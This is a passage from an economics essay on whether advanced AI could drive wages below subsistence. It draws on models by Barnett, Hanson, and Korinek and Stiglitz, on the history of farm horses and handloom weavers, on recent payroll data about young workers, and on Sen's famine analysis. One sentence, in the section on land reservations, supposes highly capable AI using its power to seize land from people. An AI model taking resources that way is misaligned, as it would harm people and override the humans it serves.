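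How far wages would have to fall to reach subsistence depends on where they start. In Barnett's formula with a fixed stock of capital, cutting a wage of $100 a day to $1 would take 100,000 times as much labour, but cutting a wage of $3 a day to $1.20 would take only ten times as much. At 2021 prices, a worker earning $1.20 a day would have 25 cents left for shelter, fuel and clean water after buying the cheapest diet with enough calories, and could not feed a child.

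## Could machines price people out of food, land and energy?

Even a worker on $1.20 a day could eat well if food became cheap enough, and most of AI's effects on farming would lower food prices. Suppose a $4 loaf includes 40 cents for land and energy and $3.60 for labour, machinery, transport and the shop. If automation cuts the $3.60 by 90% and land and energy costs stay the same, the loaf costs 76 cents. Someone whose pay has fallen from $120 a day to $30 can then buy 39 loaves a day instead of 30.

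Land and energy are different, because AI needs them too. If companies bid up land and energy prices, as in Moravec's forecast, until a loaf of bread costs $30 more, the worker earning $30 a day can't afford one. On Noahpinion, Smith compares this danger to the Colorado River, where agribusiness uses most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short. He expects governments to limit AI's energy use or tax AI's owners before people starve.

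### What happened to the horses

The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and fell below 3 million by 1960, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001). Away from farms, mostly in cities and mines, the number of horses fell faster, from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925. The number of tractors rose to about a million in 1929 and more than 4.5 million in 1960.

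Horses were expensive to keep. A grown farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year, whether or not it worked. White explains in *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* that farmers often kept one or two extra horses just for ploughing. By 1944, tractors were also saving American farmers about 760 million hours a year of looking after animals. In the US Department of Agriculture's *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, Csorba (1959) cites a study from the South in which replacing mules with a tractor cut the operating cost of some tasks by up to half.

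But machines didn't drive up the price of horses' food. Feeding horses and mules took 93 million acres of American cropland in 1915 and only 5 million in 1960, and farmers used the freed land to grow food and fibre for people. Olmstead and Rhode think this almost certainly lowered crop prices. Smith notes that calories became cheaper as horses disappeared, and that the scarce resources were city land for stables and human time. The horses' work became worth less than their keep even though their feed was getting cheaper. This supports the argument that wages can collapse, but not that machines make food unaffordable.

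Tabarrok argues that horses did badly because engines were about a hundred times better at all their tasks, which made the two nearly perfect substitutes. The money that mechanisation saved went mostly to things horses couldn't provide. He expects people to do better because they are versatile enough to move into whatever work the new spending creates.

The history of the tractor doesn't fit the first part of this argument well. Early tractors were excellent at ploughing, but White writes that they were too heavy and too low to cultivate growing corn or cotton. Horses therefore had a clear comparative advantage in cultivating, which kept them in work for a while. In 1940, about four-fifths of the farms with a tractor still had horses or mules. But since the mid-1920s manufacturers had been selling tractors that could work between rows of crops, and as these spread, farmers had less and less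 for horses to do. By 1956, about two-thirds of the farms that still used work animals used them on fewer than ten days a year.

Some of Tabarrok's readers replied that engines replaced horses because factories could make engines faster and more cheaply than breeders could raise horses. An engine then needed only a small advantage at a task to take it over. This applies even more strongly to AI, since it takes about 20 years to raise a worker but only minutes to start another copy of a program. Tabarrok's better point is that people are more versatile than horses, which could never have retrained as mechanics, but AGI could by definition learn any new job too.

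The comparison with horses fails for other reasons. Horses owned nothing, so when the land that had grown their feed was freed for other crops, farmers received the income. If the horses had owned those 93 million acres, they could have stopped working and lived on the rent. Horses also couldn't vote for government support. Their owners controlled their breeding, and much of the decline in their numbers happened because owners bred fewer replacements. Slaughter became important later. The number killed for pet food equalled 6% of the decline in 1940 and averaged about 40% of it from 1948 to 1958.

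The number of horses in the United States had recovered somewhat by 1999, to 5.3 million, nearly all kept for recreation. Moravec thought people might have a similar status among robots, as pets. People would be in the position of the horses of 1918 only if they had already lost their property and political power.

### When hunger no longer raises wages

Barnett argues that AGI would remove the floor under wages. The idea of this floor goes back to the English economist Thomas Malthus, who wrote in 1798 about how hunger limits population. Suppose people need $5 a day to live but the wage falls to $4. Once enough people have died, the wage climbs back to $5. But if companies can also use AI workers that cost $1 a day to run, they keep adding more until the wage is $1, however many people die. Barnett thinks running an AI worker could cost much less than keeping a person alive, even if computers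 never use energy more efficiently than brains do, because people get tired, forget things and lose concentration.

Few people might work for $1 a day. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* that hungry people work badly. Employers may not hire anyone at a wage too low to keep a worker healthy and productive, so people whose work was worth less than their food could be unemployed rather than badly paid.

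The economists Korinek and Stiglitz think machines could replace workers without lowering wages. In the simplest version of their model, machines are perfect substitutes for people, but wages stay the same because investors build enough other equipment for both to use. But if production also needs something that nobody can make more of, such as land, real wages fall as machines multiply and land becomes scarce, and the landowners "absorb all the rents". Even workers whose pay kept up with the price of manufactured goods could be worse off, because richer people would outbid them for housing.

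Korinek and Stiglitz also describe a longer-term model by Korinek, in which people and AI run a "Malthusian race". Both use goods to maintain themselves and increase their numbers. People need about as much food as they ever did, while the amount of computing power a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years. At first people benefit, because AI mostly uses things like silicon that people have little use for. Later, AI competes with people for land and energy, and people lose the race unless somebody intervenes.

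This model assumes that people don't or can't own the AI. If they did, its earnings would go to the owners, who might not be the people who needed the money.

Korinek and Stiglitz also think the human population might shrink without anyone starving. If homes and education became too expensive, people might have too few children to replace themselves. In principle this could lead to extinction, but slowly. If each generation were three-quarters the size of the one before, it would take more than 900 years for 8.3 billion people to become one million. That would leave people plenty of time to reverse the decline, if they still had the power to do so.

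### Falling wages in a rich economy

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, the economist Robin Hanson shows how wages could fall below subsistence while people in general became rich. In his model, companies choose between hiring a person and buying a machine that can do the same work. The yearly wage (w) therefore ends up equal to the cost of owning the machine for a year:

w = P × (I + d)

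The wage equals the machine's price multiplied by the sum of the interest rate and the rate at which the machine loses value because newer ones are cheaper. If a machine costs $100,000, the interest rate is 10%, and prices fall by 35% a year, the wage is $45,000 a year. When the machine's price halves, the wage halves too.

Hanson gives an example in which computer prices halve every two years. Once machines can replace people, the economy doubles about every 18 months, compared with every 16 years before. After 12 years, a wage of $100 a day would fall to $1.56, while total output would be about 256 times larger. Investment income of $1 a day would grow to $256 a day over the same period if it grew as fast as the economy. Hanson accepts that wages could fall below what people need to survive if machines need less, but says average human income could still rise rapidly if people kept a constant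 share of the capital.

In *What the Future Holds*, the economist Bryan Caplan says he and Hanson agreed in a conversation that people would continue to consume well above subsistence, while intelligent machines would vastly outnumber them and earn only enough to keep themselves running. That level of human consumption is an average, however, and someone who owned nothing would have only the $1.56. Hanson also finds that wages could rise with the economy if people kept buying some services that only humans can provide.

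Hanson's model treats everything the economy produces as a single good, so it can't show whether food becomes expensive compared with computers. Barnett discusses this mainly as a problem for the distant future, when there is little left to invent and so many AI workers that land for growing food is scarce throughout the solar system. His estimate of a one-in-three chance that wages fall below subsistence by 2045 must therefore depend mostly on other causes, such as AI multiplying faster than factories and railways.

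### How much land would AI need?

A rough calculation, not taken from any of these writers, shows how machines could price people out of land. The world has about 1,900 square metres of cropland per person. If a solar farm produces an average of 10 watts per square metre, that land could supply 19 kilowatts. If each AI worker uses 1 kilowatt, the cropland that now supports one person could power 19 AI workers.

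A person could live on less land than this, since farmers also use cropland to grow animal feed, cotton and fuel. If a hectare yields four tonnes of wheat a year, at about 3,400 kilocalories per kilogram, it can give 16 people 2,330 kilocalories a day. Each person would need about 600 square metres, and the same area could power six AI workers.

If land were the main thing limiting the number of AI workers, companies could easily outbid people for it. Suppose they would pay $1.60 a day for the land to power each AI worker. A plot that grows enough wheat to feed one person could power six AI workers and earn its owner about $10 a day, so nobody would grow wheat there unless it brought in at least as much. Enough calories for one person would then cost about $10 a day, instead of about $1 today. A person who did the same work as one AI worker, and earned no more than the AI cost to run, couldn't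 come close to affording this.

AI currently needs far less land than that. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity worldwide in 2025, for AI and everything else. Solar farms with the same output per square metre could produce this on about 5,500 square kilometres, an area equal to 0.035% of the world's cropland. That is about 1.4 million acres, compared with the 93 million acres that American horses and mules used in 1915. If food becomes unaffordable in the next few years, solar farms taking over cropland are very unlikely to be the cause.

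Data centres would have to use about 2,800 times as much electricity as they do now before the panels covered an area as large as all the world's cropland. But if their electricity use grew by 18% a year, the rate at which the whole economy grows in one of Korinek's scenarios, this would take only about 48 years. The panels would cover an area equal to a tenth of the cropland after about 34 years. Nobody knows whether such growth could last that long.

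### What could keep machines off the farms

Solar panels don't need fertile soil or rain, so companies would have good reason to build in deserts first. The Sahara covers about 9 million square kilometres. At 10 watts per square metre, panels covering it could produce about 90 terawatts, more than four times the world's current energy use.

The option of building in deserts would also limit what companies would pay for farmland. If building in the desert cost an extra $2,000 per hectare each year, mostly for long cables, companies wouldn't pay much more than $2,000 extra per hectare to rent a wheat field. Shared among the 16 people a hectare of wheat could feed, this would add about 34 cents a day to the cost of each person's food. Most people in rich countries would barely notice, but it is more than the worker on $1.20 a day has left after buying the cheapest diet.

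Companies could also put solar panels or wind turbines at sea, where storms and salt water would raise their costs, or put data centres in space, where sunlight is plentiful but equipment is expensive to launch and cool. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that AI might overcome one resource limit after another, and say that people use only about 0.1% of the energy the Earth receives from the sun. The figure is closer to 0.01%, since the world uses about 20 terawatts and receives roughly 170,000.

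More places to build would probably not delay a shortage for long if growth stayed rapid. At 18% a year, electricity use doubles about every four years, so doubling the available area would delay it by only about four years. People's food would be secure in the long run only if demand for land stopped growing or the law reserved some land for people.

The difficulty of making chips could slow the growth, because an AI company has no use for solar panels on a wheat field if it can't get chips. Smith and Newman disagreed about this limit. It makes the near future safer, but it wouldn't protect farmland forever if machines became able to build chip factories cheaply.

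Technology could also reduce how much land people need. If land becomes the main limit on growth, Korinek and Stiglitz expect inventors to focus on using less of it. A diet of 2,330 kilocalories a day provides about 113 watts. If a factory could turn a tenth of its electricity into food energy, it would need about 1,130 watts per person, or 113 square metres of solar panels. This is less than a fifth of the land needed to feed one person on wheat, though one AI worker would still need less land.

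Governments can protect farmland more directly by forbidding anyone to build on it. Korinek and Stiglitz propose a similar measure, which they call a human "reservation". People already own land and other scarce resources, so if nobody could sell these to AI, people could go on using them however high the price rose. Korinek and Stiglitz think a ban on sales might be necessary because AI would offer more than other people could, and because people may be less patient and take the money. Energy is used up, so people would need a permanent right to a certain amount each year. Alternatively, they could receive an income that rose with the price of land and energy.

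A commenter on *Wages under superintelligence* expects people to form their own enclaves, and points out that the Amish already live apart from much of the modern economy. But the Amish can do this because they have farms and the law protects their property. Landless labourers would have nowhere to start an enclave. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge a similar weakness in their land reservation, which works only if highly capable AI doesn't use its power to take the land.

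### Data centres and household electricity bills

Data centres already compete with households for electricity, but they don't always make it more expensive. Suppose a grid costs $100 million a year to run and sells a billion kilowatt-hours, so customers pay 10 cents for each one. A new data centre buys another 250 million. If the grid has spare capacity, its costs hardly change and the price can fall to 8 cents. If it has to add power stations and cables that cost another $50 million a year, the price rises to 12 cents.

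Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle reported in 2025 that US states where electricity demand had grown fastest since 2019 tended to have smaller price rises than other states. But a grid can run out of spare capacity, as has happened at PJM, which runs the grid for all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC.

PJM holds auctions in which it pays power stations to be available when demand is highest. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day to about $270 for the year beginning in June 2025, then to a cap of about $329 for the following year. PJM's independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres had added more than $9 billion to the cost of the 2025 contracts. That is around $140 for each person in the region, though businesses pay some of it.

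A rise of this size can hurt a poor family, but it is far too small to cause mass starvation in a rich country. The rise happens because companies can build data centres faster than anyone can build power stations and connect them to the grid. This differs from the shortage that Barnett, Korinek and Stiglitz describe, because PJM's region has enough land and fuel to produce more electricity. Until more power stations open, regulators can make data centres pay for the capacity they need, or require them to use less when the grid is short of power.

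## What past and present automation has done to workers

AI hasn't yet made food or land unaffordable, so any harm it is already doing to workers should show up first in their jobs and pay. Machines have been taking over human work for more than two centuries, and wages have risen enormously since then. But wages rose very little in the first few decades, and some workers whom machines replaced never earned as much again.

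### Displacement and new tasks

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) treats production as a collection of tasks to explain how wages can rise despite automation. When machines take over some tasks, they displace the people who did them. Two effects can offset this displacement. Automation makes goods cheaper, so customers buy more and companies need more people for the tasks machines can't do. New technology also creates tasks that didn't exist before, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect.

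Suppose a shirt factory employs 60 people to sew and 40 to cut cloth, pack shirts and deal with customers. The owner buys machines that do all the sewing, and 60 people lose their jobs. If shirts become so much cheaper that the factory sells two and a half times as many, it needs 100 people for the remaining tasks, as many as it had before. If sales rise by only half, it needs 60. New tasks, such as repairing the sewing machines, might employ another 15. Customers may also spend what they save on shirts elsewhere, which creates jobs in other industries. But if the machines are barely cheaper than the people they replace, the price of a shirt hardly changes, so sales hardly rise and few new jobs replace the 60 that were lost.

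Automating cotton spinning created work for weavers. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early eighteenth century and about 300 hours by 1795. Many people who had spun yarn at home lost their work. But the cheap yarn greatly increased demand for weavers, because nobody had yet built a practical weaving machine, and many former spinners took up weaving.

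Automation displaces workers from some tasks, and new tasks create work for people, but the two effects don't always balance. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that American employment grew more slowly over the three decades before their study because machines displaced workers faster, especially in manufacturing, new tasks appeared more slowly, and productivity grew less. Susskind argues that new work doesn't help people if machines can do it too.

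### The handloom weavers

The weavers who had benefited from the spinning machines were among the next to lose their livelihoods. They worked at home for manufacturers, who supplied yarn and paid them by the piece. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2017) that their number rose from about 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Between 1793 and 1817, they earned on average almost twice what they would have if the ratio of their pay to a building labourer's had stayed at its earlier level.

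Then their pay collapsed. The table gives Acemoglu and Johnson's figures for the cotton industry, with pay in old pence (240 to the pound).

| Year | Handloom weavers | Weekly pay | Power looms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 240 pence | Almost none |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 99 pence | 14,150 |
| 1830 | About 240,000 | 75 pence | About 100,000 by 1833 |

A parliamentary committee measured how much less food weavers' incomes could buy. Around 1800, a weaver's weekly income could buy 142 pounds of oatmeal, 100 pounds of flour, 826 pounds of potatoes or 55 pounds of meat, an average of 281 pounds. By 1818–1825 the average had fallen to 103 pounds. If the amount of each food fell by the same proportion, the later income would have bought about 52 pounds of oatmeal. For a family of six living on one weaver's income, that is roughly 2,100 kilocalories a day each, with nothing left for rent or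 fuel. The World Bank uses a slightly higher figure, 2,330, for its cheapest diet.

The weavers were petitioning for help and had reason to exaggerate, but Acemoglu and Johnson note that observers with no sympathy for them also described their poverty. By some accounts, weavers worked four days a week in the good years, but by the 1830s they worked 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week, for far less money.

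Power looms can't explain much of the fall before 1820. Allen puts their share of cotton cloth at only about 5% around 1815, and in 1820 weaving factories employed just 11,000 people. A more likely cause is that too many people had become weavers. Weaving was easy to learn and required little equipment, so the high pay had attracted thousands of newcomers, and their number kept growing after pay began to fall. Power looms did more harm later. By about 1845 they wove 95% of British cotton cloth, and most of the handloom jobs had gone.

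Some weavers stayed at their handlooms because they valued their independence and hated factory discipline. But most had few alternatives. Even if handloom weavers had taken every factory weaving job in 1820, more than 90% of them would still have needed other work, and no other industry nearby was growing fast enough to hire them. Factory owners also preferred to employ women on the power looms, because they could pay women less than handloom weavers had been earning.

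A weaver who started at 20 in 1806 would have been almost 60 when power looms had taken over nearly all the work. Younger people could go into other trades, but many older weavers spent most of their working lives getting poorer. Their poverty didn't lead to a famine that killed most of them, though, and the textile towns grew quickly. Bradford's population rose from 29,000 in 1801 to 77,000 in 1831.

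Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' experience probably also helped change Ricardo's mind about machinery. He joined a parliamentary committee on poor relief in 1819, when weavers were protesting about their pay, and published his retraction two years later.

### Why cheap labour can delay machines

When the power loom entered commercial use, it was slower than a good hand weaver. The weaver passed the thread across the loom about 65 times a minute, averaged over the working day. The first commercially successful power loom, which William Horrocks patented in 1802, made only about 35 passes a minute. It could compete partly because factories ran it for longer hours and employed cheaper workers, and partly because another new machine prepared the thread. By 1860, after many improvements, power looms averaged 200 passes a minute.

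Allen argues that the weavers' high pay helped cause their replacement. At the wages of 1800 to 1817, a power loom could undercut them at 33 shuttle passes a minute. If weavers had still earned as little relative to labourers as they did in the 1770s, the loom would have needed about 70, which would have taken many more years of expensive development. AI could likewise start replacing well-paid people while it is still worse at their jobs than they are.

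Low pay can also protect jobs for a while. In Ulster, where wages were much lower than in Britain, people still wove linen by hand in the 1840s, although power looms could weave it with only minor changes. After the famine that decade killed many people and drove many others to emigrate, workers became scarce, wages rose, and manufacturers began to install power looms. Garment workers in Bangladesh may keep their jobs longer than better-paid workers elsewhere, but only while they cost less than robots.

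The rise in Irish wages after the famine is also an example of the floor under wages that Barnett thinks AGI would remove.

### Engels' pause

British workers as a whole did better than the handloom weavers, but for decades they gained little from industrialisation. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by about 46% and the average real wage by only about 12%. Allen, who published these estimates in 2009, called this period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of Manchester's workers in the 1840s. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by about 90% and real wages by 123%. By 1900 the average worker could buy about two and a half times as much as in 1780, but almost all of that gain came after 1840.

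Historians disagree about the early figures because they count different workers' wages and measure prices differently. Acemoglu and Johnson compare several estimates of the rise in real wages between 1770 and 1833. The lowest is 8%, based on farm wages and Allen's price index. A series by Charles Feinstein gives 21%, and one by Gregory Clark gives 40%. Even Clark's figure amounts to only about 0.5% a year. But output per worker was growing by only about 0.6% a year, so if Clark is right, wages barely lagged behind it.

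Acemoglu and Johnson think the debate over prices has mostly been settled in favour of Allen's index. They conclude that average real wages were roughly flat from the end of the eighteenth century until 1820, and probably didn't start to rise steadily until the 1830s. They consider the collapse in handloom weavers' pay indisputable under any price index.

Economists have explained the pause in several ways. Allen argued that the new factories needed a lot of capital, which was scarce, so profits took a growing share of income. In his account, wages caught up once owners had reinvested enough of those profits. Acemoglu and Johnson emphasise that industry created few new tasks for workers before the railways, and that such tasks didn't become widespread until after about 1850. They also point to politics. Fewer than 10% of British men could vote before 1832, and workers had no legal right to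 bargain collectively, so employers could keep most of the gains.

These explanations can all be partly right, but they have different implications for AI. If the problem was a shortage of capital, investment could eventually raise wages again, as in models where people still have tasks that machines can't do. If the problem was a lack of new tasks, wages would recover only if AI created work that people do better than AI. And if workers were poor mainly because they had no political power, modern voters might not have to wait 50 years for their share, because they could tax the owners long before wages recovered.

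### AI and young workers

The most detailed evidence on AI comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks 3.5 to 5 million full-time American workers each month from January 2021 to June 2026, all at companies that stayed in the data throughout. It sorts occupations into five groups by how easily large language models could automate their tasks, and compares employment across the groups since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

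They find no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment at these companies grew by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed group of occupations. But the most exposed occupations hired fewer early-career workers. For every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, the two most exposed groups had about 89 in June 2026, while the other three had about 110. The exposed occupations therefore had 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others, up from 15% a year earlier. Older workers had no comparable gap.

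Companies created this gap mostly by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing the ones they had. Young workers in exposed jobs were less likely than before to leave or lose them. A recent college graduate might therefore find it much harder to get a job in customer service, even if people already working there might notice little change.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly asked Claude to do tasks for them, but not in those where users mostly worked with it on tasks. This fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's distinction between machines that replace people and technology that gives them more to do. However, conversations with one chatbot are only a rough guide to how employers use AI.

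Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at the knowledge people learn from textbooks, which is most of what beginners know. Experienced workers also know things they have learned on the job, such as how to calm an angry client. If this is right, companies that use AI instead of hiring beginners could have no experienced workers to promote in 20 years, even if AI never learns those skills.

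### Is AI really the cause?

The Harvard economist David Deming doubts that AI is the main reason for the weak job market for beginners. He told OPB (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026) that companies started hiring fewer junior workers about six months before ChatGPT came out, and that remote work is a better explanation. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely. One plausible reason is that beginners are harder to train when their colleagues work from home.

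Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree that employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations was already falling relative to the least exposed before ChatGPT. It had risen by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, but that gain had disappeared by November 2022. If companies had only been correcting for the pandemic boom, the decline should have stopped there, but it continued for about another 17 points.

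Remote work doesn't seem to explain the rest. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for it, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations shrinks only from about 18 points to 15. They also find slower growth in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. But the economists Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounted for much more of the pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed that method as closely as they could with the payroll data and still found a link with AI, so the disagreement may come from the data.

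Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Exposed jobs tend to require degrees, and the gap falls from 18 points to 9 after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation. The drop could mean that the pandemic left students with a worse education and employers noticed. It could also mean that AI does the kind of work people go to college to learn, in which case the adjustment would hide part of AI's effect. But young people also lost ground in exposed occupations that employ few graduates, which poor college teaching can't explain.

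A more serious problem is that the gap is much smaller in government survey data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 13 points in ADP's payroll data but only about 2 points in the American Community Survey, and the true figure could plausibly have been zero. ADP's clients are larger than the average American company, and its sample has a disproportionate number of jobs exposed to AI. In a summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they can't yet tell how much of the gap AI has caused.

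Other evidence is mixed. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites further studies that found companies in the United States and Britain began hiring fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI in 2022. But the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that 85% of young American graduates work in occupations that have grown strongly in recent years. It also argues that AI is unlikely to be driving the weak job market, because unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, whose jobs are less exposed. That is a good reason to think AI isn't the only cause, but a general slowdown could be hurting both groups while AI does a little extra harm to graduates.

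Even recent graduates are far from mass unemployment. Conversable Economist's *the job market for recent college graduates* (2026) puts their unemployment rate at a little over 5%, although the gap between their rate and that of graduates of all ages seems to be widening.

### Why pay hasn't fallen

Pay has barely changed so far. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in inflation-adjusted base salaries between occupations more and less exposed to AI. People who stayed in exposed jobs got slightly smaller raises than others, but this was true at every age, and young people starting new jobs earned about as much as they would have without the exposure. The data leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, which make up a large part of pay in many exposed jobs, so some changes in pay could be missing from these results.

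The handloom weavers' pay, by contrast, fell by more than half while their number was still growing. Manufacturers paid them for each piece of cloth and could lower the rate at any time, and anyone who could get a loom could join the trade. Employers today rarely cut salaries, so when they need less work from people, they are more likely to stop hiring. Pay could then fall later, once more people are competing for the remaining jobs.

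Another possibility is that AI lowers pay for some workers and raises it for others. If AI takes over the simple parts of a job, the people who keep the job spend more time on difficult work and may earn more. If it takes over the difficult parts, more people can do what is left, and pay may fall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think these effects could be cancelling each other out, at least in the short run.

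### When bottlenecks give way

AI can greatly speed up one part of a job without producing much more of the final product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. People still have to decide what to build, test it and persuade customers to use it.

Suppose a new piece of software takes 100 hours of work, 36 of them spent writing code. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, those 36 hours become 13 and the whole job takes 77, so the same team can release about 30% more software. Even if coding took no time at all, the other 64 hours of work would limit the increase to 56%. That limit would disappear if AI could do the other work too.

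Radiology is an example of a bottleneck that has lasted longer than experts expected. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. A year later, an AI model beat them on some tests of reading scans. Yet Garicano notes that demand for radiologists and their pay are at all-time highs. He says this is because hospitals still need a person to handle unusual cases and take legal responsibility. As long as they do, better AI can make radiologists more productive without replacing them.

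A radiologist's high salary doesn't mean the bottleneck will last. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can soar shortly before they collapse. If AI started handling the unusual cases and could legally sign the reports, hospitals could soon need far fewer radiologists. The same could happen to experienced software engineers if AI became as good at choosing and testing projects as it is at writing code.

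Current data can therefore help us judge how quickly AI is spreading and which workers it is hurting, but we can't predict wages after full automation from steady employment today. We would learn more if companies started releasing software as fast as AI could write it, or if experienced workers in exposed occupations began to lose jobs as beginners have. Falling pay for new hires would be another warning sign. Total employment might not fall until much later. In 1820, more people were weaving cotton by hand than ever before, although power looms had been in commercial use for more than 15 years.

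## Would people whose work is not needed be fed?

A worker whose pay has collapsed can still eat if someone gives her food or the money to buy it. Famines are the best evidence of when people provide that help and when they don't, because in many of them people starved while their neighbours ate well or merchants shipped grain away.

### How people starve when there is food

*Poverty and Famines* (Sen, 1981) explains famines by the loss of entitlements, meaning people's ways of getting food. Sen treats the total amount of food as only one influence on those entitlements. A person can starve because what she has to sell, which may be only her labour, no longer buys enough food.

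Suppose a village barber gives ten haircuts a day and his family needs two kilograms of rice a day. He can feed them as long as each haircut earns him enough to buy 200 grams. A failed harvest could make rice too expensive for him. But he could also become unable to feed his family when the district has grown as much rice as ever, if soldiers stationed nearby buy up the rice or his neighbours lose their incomes and stop getting their hair cut.

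In his 1985 lecture *Food, Economics and Entitlements*, Sen distinguishes boom famines from slump famines. In a boom famine, some people get richer and outbid the rest for food. In a slump famine, people lose their incomes and can't afford food even at ordinary prices. If AI companies bid up the price of land until bread became unaffordable, the result would resemble a boom famine. A collapse in wages would look more like the 1973 slump famine in Ethiopia's Wollo province. Drought had ruined farmers and herders there, but food prices hardly rose, because people had no money to bid them up. Traders carried some food out of the province to sell.

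Sen thinks social security, more than wealth, protects people in rich countries from famine. He wrote that without it, the high unemployment Britain and America had at the time would have caused widespread starvation. He thinks a country is especially vulnerable when many of its people have come to depend on wages but it hasn't yet built a system to support those who lose them. Many poorer countries are in this position now.

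### The Bengal famine of 1943

Sen's main example is Bengal, then a province of British India with about 60 million people. Japan conquered neighbouring Burma in 1942, which cut off Burmese rice, and that October a cyclone damaged Bengal's winter crop. The government was also paying for a huge military build-up, largely by printing money. The wholesale price of rice in Calcutta rose from about 14 rupees a maund (37 kilograms) in December 1942 to 37 rupees in August 1943.

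Rural wages lagged far behind. The table converts Sen's figures for unskilled men in Birbhum district into kilograms.

| Month | Daily wage (rupees) | Price of 1 kg of rice (rupees) | Rice a day's wage could buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1941 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 2.5 kg |
| November 1942 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.9 kg |
| May 1943 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.6 kg |
| January 1944 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 1.6 kg |

In May 1943, a labourer's pay for a day bought rice containing about 2,100 kilocalories, less than the World Bank's cheapest diet provides for one person. A labourer with a family had to share that rice, and he earned nothing on days without work.

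People who sold services or small luxuries did even worse. By that summer, the price of a haircut in the district's market at Bolpur bought less than a fifth as much rice as in December 1941, and the price of milk bought a little more than a fifth as much. Fishermen had another problem, because in May 1942 the authorities had removed boats that could carry more than ten people from much of the delta to keep them out of Japanese hands.

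People who grew rice were much safer. In a survey of 386 villages cited by Sen, 1.3% of peasants and share-croppers became destitute between January 1943 and May 1944, compared with 4.6% of farm labourers and 9.6% of fishermen. Share-croppers could be as poor as labourers, but they received part of the crop, so they could eat their earnings whatever rice cost. Another survey, of five villages in the badly hit district of Faridpur, found that the famine had "wiped off" 40% of labourers' families but only 6% of peasant and share-cropper families.

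Calcutta's regular workforce mostly escaped starvation. The government had promised to maintain the food supply to the city's industries during the war, and its schemes with employers guaranteed food to more than a million workers and their dependants. The people starving in the streets were mainly villagers who had walked to the city to find food.

Osmani's *The Entitlement Approach to Famine* puts the death toll at two to three million, roughly 3% to 5% of the population. Many victims died of cholera, malaria or smallpox. The death rate peaked in December 1943, months after the worst of the starvation.

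### Did Bengal have enough rice?

By Sen's figures, Bengal had about 5% less rice in 1943 than its average for the previous five years, but 13% more than in 1941, when there was no famine. After correcting the crop estimates, adding wheat and allowing for population growth, he calculated that Bengal had about 9% more grain per person in 1943 than in 1941. He concluded that the famine had much more to do with who could afford food than with how much there was.

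Sen's critics think the harvest was far worse than these figures suggest. Bowbrick, in *How Sen's Theory Can Cause Famines*, accuses Sen of misrepresenting his sources in more than 30 places. Bowbrick's *The Bengal Famine* describes how officials blamed speculators for the high prices and released grain in Calcutta to frighten them into selling. But the same officials struggled to buy rice in the countryside, which is hard to explain if farmers and merchants had plenty. The historian Mark Tauger used yields from rice research stations to argue in 2003 that a fungus had destroyed much more of the 1942 crop than official estimates allowed for.

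The crop estimates were rough enough that Bengal could have had a serious shortage. But a shortage can't explain why farm labourers were so much more likely to starve than share-croppers or Calcutta's factory workers. Sen's account of who went hungry therefore holds up even if he was wrong about the total food supply. If there was a shortage, though, Bengal is weaker evidence that millions can starve when food is plentiful, as it might be under full automation. Bangladesh in 1974 is a better example. Floods deprived labourers of work and a famine followed, although Sen found that there was slightly more food per person than before.

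If food itself is scarce, giving people money helps less, because it also raises food prices. In 1800, Malthus argued that parish payments to the English poor had pushed up the price of grain, but that many more people would have starved without them. Sen turns this argument into a small model.

Suppose a village has 100 loaves of bread a day. Ten rich people have $100 each and spend a tenth of it on bread, while 90 poor people have $1 each and spend all of it. Together they spend $190, so a loaf costs $1.90 and each poor person gets about half a loaf. The village then takes $9 from each rich person and gives $1 to each poor person. Spending on bread rises to $271 and a loaf costs $2.71, but each poor person now gets about three-quarters of a loaf. The extra bread comes from the rich, who cut back from about five loaves each to about three.

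Payments can therefore save lives even when they make food more expensive. They stop working only if an equal share of the food would be too little to live on. In that case, somebody has to grow or import more.

### Famine in India under British rule

Noah Smith's historical example of markets taking resources from the poor also comes from India. He writes on Noahpinion that growing cash crops is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions of people there in the late 1800s.

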